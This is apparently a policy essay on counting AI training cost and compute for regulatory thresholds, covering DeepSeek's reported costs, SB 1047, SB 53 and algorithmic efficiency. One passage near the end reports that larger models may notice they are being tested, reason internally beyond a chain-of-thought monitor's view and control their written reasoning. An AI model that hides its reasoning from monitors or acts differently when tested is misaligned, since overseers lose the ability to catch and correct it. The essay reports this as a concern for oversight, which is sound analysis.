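
DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually detailed account of the training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. It noted that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

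DeepSeek calls the 2,048 chips "our cluster", so the $2 an hour may be what similar chips would cost to rent and not what the company paid. The total also appears to leave out the cost of training V3's teacher, a model from the R1 series. But R1 starts from V3's pre-trained base, so including each model's full cost in the other's total could count the same work twice.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but published no cost for it until a later version of its paper appeared in the journal Nature, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the same rent:

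| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier version trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

These hours leave out the training of V3's base model and the trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to go ahead with the full-sized one. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

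Before DeepSeek published R1's cost, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times too high. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of V3's pre-training. But R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours allow at most 5.5 × 10^23 operations at the peak speed Epoch AI assumed for the H800, and about 1.3 × 10^23, or 4% of V3's pre-training, at the 23% utilisation it calculated for that pre-training. The widely quoted share of a fifth looks too high. Epoch AI did better with V3, whose reported cost it found plausible and, if anything, high for a model of that design.

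Comparisons between developers easily mix costs of different scope. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3's $5.576 million in the same column as $530,000 for MiniMax-M1. The MiniMax figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It leaves out the cost of the base model and of the further pre-training on 7.5 trillion tokens that MiniMax did before the reinforcement learning.

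### Why outside estimates are so much higher

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, reject the $6 million figure, saying that using it is like treating one part on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek has invested more than $500 million in AI chips, that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, and that operating them costs another $944 million.

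These estimates cover the resources available to the company rather than the cost of V3. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two companies use them for trading, serving customers, research and training. V3's pre-training used 2,048 chips for less than two months, while Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 comparable ones.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* puts a year of DeepSeek's operations at closer to $500 million, including a large technical staff (the V3 report has 139 technical authors). It also estimates that experiments for V3's pre-training took two to four times as much compute as the reported run. Post-training takes experiments too. The Tülu 3 team fine-tuned about 1,000 versions before it was happy with its method.

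| Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | Turning V3's base model into R1 |
| $5.6 million | V3's official training |
| $11 million to $22 million | Experiments for V3's pre-training, at $2 an hour |
| About $500 million | A year of the company's operations |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer |

A law with a $100 million threshold would not cover V3 if the threshold applied to the cost of each model, even if the developer had to include the experiments, but it would probably cover DeepSeek if the threshold applied to a company's annual spending.

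### Three ways to value a training run

The most detailed public study of training costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Their preferred method charges a run for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, which makes the hardware charge approximately

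value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The chip's value includes its share of the servers and network equipment. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the 28% annual loss expressed as a continuous rate. If a chip and its share of the other equipment cost $40,000 new, a run that starts immediately costs about $1.47 per chip-hour. The same run started a year later costs $1.07 because the hardware has already lost some of its value.

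Cottier and colleagues' second method multiplies chip-hours by the rent that cloud companies charge. This gives costs about twice as high on average. They expect it to overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their chips or have private deals. The third method adds experiments, failed attempts and research staff. It takes much more work, so they applied it to only four models.

They estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million by the first method and that buying the hardware cost $800 million. If GPT-4 is typical, the rental method would give about $80 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, CTV News reports. His figure and the $40 million estimate could both be right, since his may include experiments, staff or several models.

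The choice of method has much less effect on the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that costs for frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year using the first method and 2.5 using rental prices. At the lower rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Actual growth seems to have been slower. A chart by Poleg, a commentator who tracks Epoch AI's estimates, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, while the trend implied a rise of about eighteenfold.

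### What each method leaves out

| Expense | Cloud rent | Lost hardware value plus electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network equipment | Included | Included |
| Electricity | Included | Included |
| Buildings | Included | Left out |
| Idle capacity | Partly included, because rents must cover a cloud company's unused chips | Left out |
| Failed runs and experiments | Only if the rule counts their hours | Only if the rule counts their hours |
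| The developer's staff | Left out | Left out |
| Data licences | Left out | Left out |
| Outputs bought from other models | Left out | Left out |

Leaving out buildings and other facilities can make a development cost figure much lower. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. A developer that owns its data centre and counts only its servers could therefore leave out up to 40% of the cost.

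Chips also lose value while idle, but the first method doesn't assign that loss to any run. If a developer uses its chips 60% of the time and spreads their full cost over only those hours, each chip-hour costs two thirds more. A failed run is different because its hours appear in the developer's records, so a rule can require the developer to include them.

Staff costs are large and hard to estimate. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs, compared with 2 to 6% for energy. When equity was excluded, staff accounted for 19 to 33%. For most of the models, they had to guess how much time the listed contributors had spent on the work, and their assumptions ranged from 5% to 80%. Even a company with its own payroll records would have to estimate some of these costs, because engineers often work on several models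 at once and shares in a private company have no market price.

The cost of a data licence is easy to count when a developer buys the data for one model. If the developer instead pays $50 million for a news archive and trains five models on it, a rule could assign $10 million to each model or all $50 million to the first. An annual licence would spread the cost in yet another way.

Model outputs also have a clear price, but it is a poor guide to the computation used to produce them. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.20 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, which performed about as well. A developer buying 100 billion tokens to train its own model would have paid $220,000 for R1's outputs or $6 million for o1's. Epoch AI thinks most of the gap comes from OpenAI's larger profit margin.

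### How much of the budget goes on final runs

Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute for the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and fine-tuning. This makes the final run 25 to 83% of the total compute. They based the range mostly on GPT-3 and two other models from 2022 or earlier.

More recent evidence suggests that the final run's share is smaller. Denain and Wu's estimates are all below that range, from 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI to 22.6% at MiniMax. They are lower partly because a company's research budget also pays for work that contributes to no particular model. Still, a regulator that multiplied the cost of a final run by four would account for less than half of OpenAI's research compute spending.

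Anthropic's stock-market filing gives its spending on serving customers, but that isn't enough to separate final runs from other training and research.

### The cost tests in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had one of the clearest rules for valuing compute. It would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. The bill set lower thresholds for fine-tuned versions of covered models, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

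With a market price, a company that owns its chips and one that rents them get the same cost for the same chip-hours, and a developer can't lower its total by negotiating a discount. But the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of the average price. The price of a chip-hour depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and the location, and a developer near the cost threshold would have had a reason to base its estimate on a cheap combination.

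A model was covered only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost threshold could only exclude models above the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 operations, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost $84 million and not been covered. The cost threshold for fine-tuning would have excluded no models at that price, because the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to meet the compute threshold would have cost $21 million, enough to exceed the cost threshold.

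The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used the same $100 million line. It counted only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates. If final runs are between a tenth and a quarter of research spending, a developer could have spent $400 million to $1 billion on research compute for a model before it reached the line. The bill applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

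### One run at two prices

Llama 3 405B shows how much the price per chip-hour affects a cost figure. Its training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which costs $61.7 million at $2 an hour and $123.4 million at $4 an hour. The cost reaches $100 million at about $3.24 an hour. SB 1047 would not have covered the model at any price, because its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the law's threshold of 10^26. Under a law with only a cost test, coverage could have depended on the price used.

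Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rents for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. For a run of 40 million chip-hours, a rise from $2 to $2.60 an hour increases the cost from $80 million to $104 million. If a rule's threshold lies between those amounts and the rule uses the price at the start of training, two companies could do identical runs a few months apart and only the later one would be covered.

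The number format can change the cost even more. Suppose a training run needs 1.1 × 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. In the 16-bit format, the run takes 77 million chip-hours and costs $154 million at $2 per chip-hour. In the 8-bit format, the chips are twice as fast, so the run costs $77 million. SB 1047 would have covered the first model but not the second, although both took the same number of operations.

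### Cost compared with compute as a trigger

Erben and colleagues think cost thresholds are feasible, but harder to implement than compute thresholds and of little added benefit. They estimate that computing operations get cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as many operations after five years. SB 1047 would have loosened its threshold further by raising the dollar amount with inflation. Erben and colleagues add that this loosening may matter less if the threshold is meant to follow the frontier, because the largest training runs are growing too. Still, the rise in hardware rental prices in 2026 suggests that a regulator couldn't correct for price changes with a fixed annual adjustment.

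Their other objection is that there is no standard for whether to include expenses such as staff and experiments. A law could settle this by counting only compute at a published price, as SB 1047 did. But the cost is then chip-hours multiplied by a price, so it adds little to a count of operations except changes in rental prices. Including staff and data would capture spending that a compute count misses, but it would also require valuing employees' shares and dividing salaries between projects.

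Casper and colleagues want a cost trigger alongside the compute trigger partly because invoices record purchases. A developer that buys another company's model outputs may not know how much compute went into them, but an auditor can check what it paid. Casper and colleagues compare estimating the missing compute to the "fair value" estimates accountants make for assets without a clear price.

This is a good reason to record what developers buy, but a weaker reason to treat the amount they pay as a sign of capability, as the prices of R1 and o1 show. A seller can also change its price suddenly. Epoch AI thought R1's training had required 2 trillion tokens. To check its estimate for R1, it calculated what DeepSeek's own service would charge for that many. The total was $2.2 million at the original price and $600,000 at a temporary discount.

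Invoices are also least useful where a developer does most of the work itself. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. An auditor could trace Anthropic's spending through its cloud bills, but Google would have to calculate an internal price for its own chips. DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate reasoning from another DeepSeek model, so it would have had no invoice for that reasoning.

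Casper and colleagues also suggest checking cost and compute figures against each other to catch errors or fraud. Even a vague cost figure can help. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10^26 model. At $7 million for 10^25 operations, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, so the two statements are consistent. If the developer had reported the same cost and only 5 × 10^24 operations, a regulator would have had a reason to ask how the rest of the money was spent.

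Cost seems a worse measure than compute for a single model, because reasonable valuation methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two for the same training run, and by far more if one method counts the purchase of hardware. Cost works better for whole companies, which don't have to divide their spending between models.

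## Whether compute tracks capability and risk, however it is counted

Even if regulators settled every dispute about runs, chips and prices, and every developer reported an exact total, a model with a high total might be less capable than one with a low total, and the more capable of two models might do less harm. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 can be used to check part of this. They suggest that compute is a fair guide to general capability among models trained in similar ways at about the same time, but a much worse guide across several years or different training methods.

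### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

In December 2026 Kaplan compared the pre-training loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reported these figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
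| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the base model behind o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 2.6% higher, on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that compounds to a probability about 13 times as high for the whole passage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

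The three Claude models gained ten points in about eight months, with almost no change in loss. That is slightly faster than the usual gain for Anthropic's best models, which the company has put at about 13.6 points a year.

The index is not precise enough to support conclusions about small differences in score. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) a score of 134.3, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7. That range includes both Anthropic's figure of 133 and GPT-4.5's 137. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much harder to explain as measurement error, even if, as Lewis argues, equal steps on such a scale need not be equal improvements.

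Pre-training loss, however, depends on the data and the training method as well as the amount of compute, and it doesn't reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning. The three Claude models could therefore have had the same loss but quite different total training compute. Kaplan's comparison shows that pre-training alone doesn't determine capability, but it doesn't rule out that total compute does.

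If Epoch AI's estimate of o1's extra training is right, an exact count of compute would have risen by less than 10%, while the capability score rose by 15.5 points. Even if o3's extra training took ten times as much compute as o1's, the total would only have doubled, while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly by making the pre-trained model larger, gained ten points over GPT-4o.

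OpenAI's longer record has the same pattern until late 2025. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. There is some doubt about the measurements because OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the sample of test text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

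Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. That is a reason not to dismiss pre-training. But thezvi points out that the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results, because so much else improves at the same time.

### What "under 10^26" means under California's law

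Kaplan said that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude had usually been too high, and confirmed that most of the 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI scaling at the forum LessWrong, made one such estimate. In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov says he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format. He now guesses that Anthropic used half as many chips and the slower 16-bit format, which together would cut the total to about a quarter of his first estimate, below California's threshold.

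Whether a model is legally below that threshold depends on what Anthropic included in the figure. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that it includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so it seems to cover the phases that SB 53 names. He did not specify whether "reinforcement learning" means only the updates or also the samples, or whether the figure includes teacher models and synthetic data.

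How Anthropic counts compute across successive versions of a model could matter as much. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training old models instead of always starting again, and that some Opus versions may have learned from a larger model, Mythos. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, releases an improved version after another 2 × 10^25, and releases a third after another 3 × 10^25. If the developer counts only the new work, each release took fewer than 10^26 operations. But the cumulative total for the third release is 1.1 × 10^26, which would probably make it a frontier model under SB 53.

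The word "most" also matters because SB 53 makes a company a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single frontier model, as National Law Review explains. Nesov reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. If even one of them is, the law covers Anthropic as a company. Its smaller models could still be exempt from duties that apply model by model, such as the transparency reports.

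McCandlish thinks that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation because the law relies on this threshold. If so, the law has already missed a case, though this is a company's reading of the law, not a regulator's. Without a breakdown of the totals, it is impossible to say which Claude models, if any, SB 53 leaves out.

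Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Anthropic's argument is partly against its own interest, which makes it more credible. But nobody outside the company can check the totals. Anthropic is also a regulated developer that has just sold shares to the public, and claiming to need less compute than its rivals is good publicity.

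Where the threshold is set may soon matter more in California. In November 2026 the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### How algorithmic efficiency lowers the total

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves when researchers find better designs, cleaner data or better ways to train. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many models on one capability scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six each year.

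At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute required would drop below the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore offset about 15 months of progress.

In a smaller example, Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's later methods are three times as efficient. An equally capable model would now take 10^26 operations, which is right at California's threshold, while the original would have been well above it. The operation count for Fable and the efficiency gain are both guesses.

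The sixfold estimate is itself uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Gain over two years | Operations needed after two years to match a model that took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 100 times | 10^24 |

The later model's training compute would still be just above the EU threshold in the top row, but only a tenth of the threshold in the bottom row.

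Leaving some compute out of the count can make efficiency seem to grow faster than it does. For example, a developer might match a two-year-old model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, with a run of only 10^24, an apparent 36-fold gain. But if the new developer also used 5 × 10^24 operations on a teacher model and synthetic data, and the old one used neither, the real gain is sixfold over the two years, or about 2.4-fold a year. If both developers had left out the same share of their compute, the measured rate would be the same as with a full count.

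Mistaken estimates of training compute can have the opposite effect. If researchers have overestimated the compute used to train recent models, as Kaplan says outsiders did with Claude, those models needed less compute to reach their scores, and efficiency has grown faster than the researchers think. No published work has yet made clear which of the two errors is larger.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers use a lot of compute on the experiments that lead to better methods. Counting all of those experiments would capture some of the effort behind an efficient model. But once a method exists, the developer can use it in every later model without repeating the experiments. A rival that learns of the method can do the same,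 so its total would be low even under a rule that counted every experiment it ran.

Capability has probably not grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and it attributes this to reasoning models. A threshold based on older scaling trends would therefore have gone out of date sooner than expected.

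In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries that this also weakens proposals for international agreements that monitor large computing clusters. If training a dangerous model takes fewer operations each year, clusters too small for anyone to monitor will eventually be large enough to do it. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require, and thinks matching the best current models would still take 10^26 operations or more.

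### Comparing the sizes of the errors

Converting counting errors into time makes them easier to compare with efficiency gains. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a sixfold counting error is equivalent to 12 months of progress.

| Source of the difference | Factor | Equivalent progress at sixfold a year | Equivalent progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
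| Average gap between two estimates of the same run | 1.4 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Choice between four published counting rules, for the invented project | 3 | 7 months | 12 months |
| Adding synthetic data, experiments and the teacher in the first imaginary distillation project | 4.7 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Counting all research compute instead of final runs | 4 to 10 | 9 to 15 months | 15 to 25 months |

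Disagreements about utilisation or attention are equivalent to a few months of progress at most, while disagreements about which runs to count can be equivalent to a year or more. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged for two years, efficiency gains will usually change its meaning by more than any of these choices, unless the slower rate of improvement is right and the counting rule leaves out nearly all the research.

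California's figure of 10^26 operations is older, since it comes from the federal order of October 2023. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year for the three years since, matching what 10^26 operations could have produced then would now take about 5 × 10^23. At threefold a year, it would take about 4 × 10^24, which is also below even the EU threshold.

Efficiency gains that spread across the industry lower the compute needed for every new model, so they don't change how two models released in the same month rank by compute. Differences in counting can change that ranking, because if one developer counts its teacher model and another doesn't, their totals could differ by a factor of three even though they did the same work. A regulator can revise the threshold every year to allow for general progress, but that wouldn't make the two totals comparable.

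A better counting rule mainly makes the threshold fairer between companies at a given time, and keeping the threshold meaningful over the years depends mostly on revising it regularly. Neither corrects for a developer that is much more efficient than its rivals, as Anthropic believes it is. If one company needs 6 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain capability and another needs 1.2 × 10^26, only the less efficient company crosses California's threshold, even if both report their totals accurately.

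How far a regulator should lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. One meant to catch models with a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner make a pathogen, has to fall as fast as efficiency improves, and it will soon cover models that universities and small firms can afford. One meant to find the current leading models only has to follow the compute that leading developers use, which for Anthropic seems to have grown less than outsiders thought.

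### Compute used after training

The count of a model's training compute stays the same however much compute people use to run the finished model. When OpenAI introduced o1, its charts showed the model's score on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to about 80% as the compute used for answering rose a hundredfold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found in 2026 that larger budgets for running models raised the capability it measured.

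Improving a model's score through more inference can take a far smaller increase in compute than the same improvement through training. In OpenAI's charts, the score rose only about half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute as with inference compute. If the trend had continued that far, a gain that took 100 times as much inference compute would have taken about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

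Adding inference to the count wouldn't make it track capability or risk better. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 million tokens on one very long task uses 2 × 10^19 operations. That is one part in 500,000 of the EU threshold, so the total would barely change, even if the long attempt succeeded where a short one had failed. Half a million tasks of the same length would add 10^25 operations, but the total would then mostly measure how popular the model was.

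A regulator could instead ask how the model performs at several inference budgets. That would be a capability test, with the difficulties such tests have, and it could happen only after training.

A government could pay for a hundred attempts at every step of an attack, but a criminal group may not be able to. The price of inference falls over time, though, so an ability that only a few well-funded groups can afford when a model comes out may be affordable to many more people two years later, even though the model's training compute total hasn't changed.

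### What compute still predicts

Compute is a better guide to capability among models trained in the same period and in a similar way. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a good pair to compare, because neither had the reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 was larger, had a lower loss, and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 as the best non-reasoning model up to its release in February 2025.

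GPT-4.5's lead was modest, however. It scored fewer than five points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's small, fast models, which had scored 135.8 earlier that month. The extra scale also did not help equally with everything. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-4.5 was four points ahead of Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the general index. For a regulator worried about cyberattacks, coding ability might have been the more useful measure.

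The comparison no longer holds once training methods differ. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in the same month as GPT-4.5, and it scored 140, three points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that the model would not count as a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most new Claude models are still below 10^26.

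Compute is a better guide to which of two models is more capable when their totals are far apart. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten times as much compute adds 12 points to a model's score, and that differences in data and method typically raise or lower the score by 6 points. A model with a thousand times the compute of another would be expected to lead by 36 points, so differences in data and method would rarely reverse the order. With ten times the compute, the expected lead would be 12 points, and the order would sometimes be reversed. With 1.5 times the compute, the expected lead would be about 2 points, and the totals would be almost no help in telling which model was better. This helps explain why studies that cover a huge range of model sizes find a strong relationship between compute and capability, while comparisons between a few leading models often don't.

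Erben and colleagues found that larger runs tend to have lower loss, and the 231 models behind that finding cover such a range. Anthropic's models may fit the pattern too. Nesov guesses that the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, are the ones that took more than 10^26 operations. If so, ranking the company's models by compute would put its strongest at the top, though a threshold of 10^26 would leave out others close to the frontier.

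This is decent evidence for using compute to separate a year's largest models from the thousands of small ones, but weak evidence that models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differ in capability, even if both totals are exact.

### From capability to harm

Two copies of a model have the same training compute and underlying capability, but they can pose very different risks. The developer might offer one through a service that refuses dangerous requests and monitors for misuse, while thieves publish the weights of the other, which lets anyone remove its safeguards.

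Some invented figures illustrate how much safeguards can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a certain kind of attack, that 5% of them would manage it with the model's full help, and that defenders stop half of those attacks. That leaves 25 successful attacks a year. If the developer's safeguards block 98% of the people who try, the expected number falls to one every two years. This fifty-fold difference is larger than two years of efficiency gains at Ho and colleagues' rate, and it would not appear in any training record.

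The same holds for the other figures in the example. If ten times as many people have access to the model, more of them are likely to want to misuse it. Connecting the model to a laboratory's equipment or a company's network gives it ways to do harm that it lacks in a chat window.

Even a good test of a dangerous ability measures only part of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which beginners simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeed without the model and 12% with it, the model adds little, but 40% with it would be alarming. The test estimates how much the model could help an attacker, but gives little information about how likely an attack is. The Forum notes that developers' safety frameworks list abilities that would pose intolerable risks "in the absence of sufficient" safeguards, which doesn't establish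 how large the risk is once safeguards are in place.

People who agree on how capable a model is can still disagree about how much safeguards reduce its risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he considers the industry's best practice woefully inadequate for the far more powerful systems that companies are trying to build. If he is right, capability will become a better guide to risk as models improve, because safeguards will prevent less of the risk. On Amodei's view, two equally capable models could still pose very different risks.

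Risks from the model's own behaviour may not all rise with compute. Anthropic's larger models scored better than its smaller ones on tests for misaligned behaviour, though they may have noticed that they were being tested. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads their written reasoning can't see it. He says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when asked to. A larger model might therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does, and a single compute total can't represent both.

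Someone who favours a compute threshold could fairly answer that it is meant to identify models that would be dangerous without safeguards, so that somebody checks whether the safeguards work. It was never meant to measure the harm that remains once they are in place. The European Commission takes this view when it refuses to exempt a model because of its safety measures. On this view, it does not matter that a well-protected model and a stolen copy have the same compute total, because both deserve a close look.

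This answer works for harms that come from a model's peak abilities, such as help with weapons, but less well for harms that come from wide use. A mediocre model that advises a hundred million people about their health could do a lot of damage through ordinary mistakes, and the number of users would predict that damage better than the number of operations. The answer also leaves out timing. A developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it, so Kaplan suggests a delay before developers use a new frontier model internally to build its successor. A compute total could help a regulator decide which models such a delay should cover, but not how long it should be.
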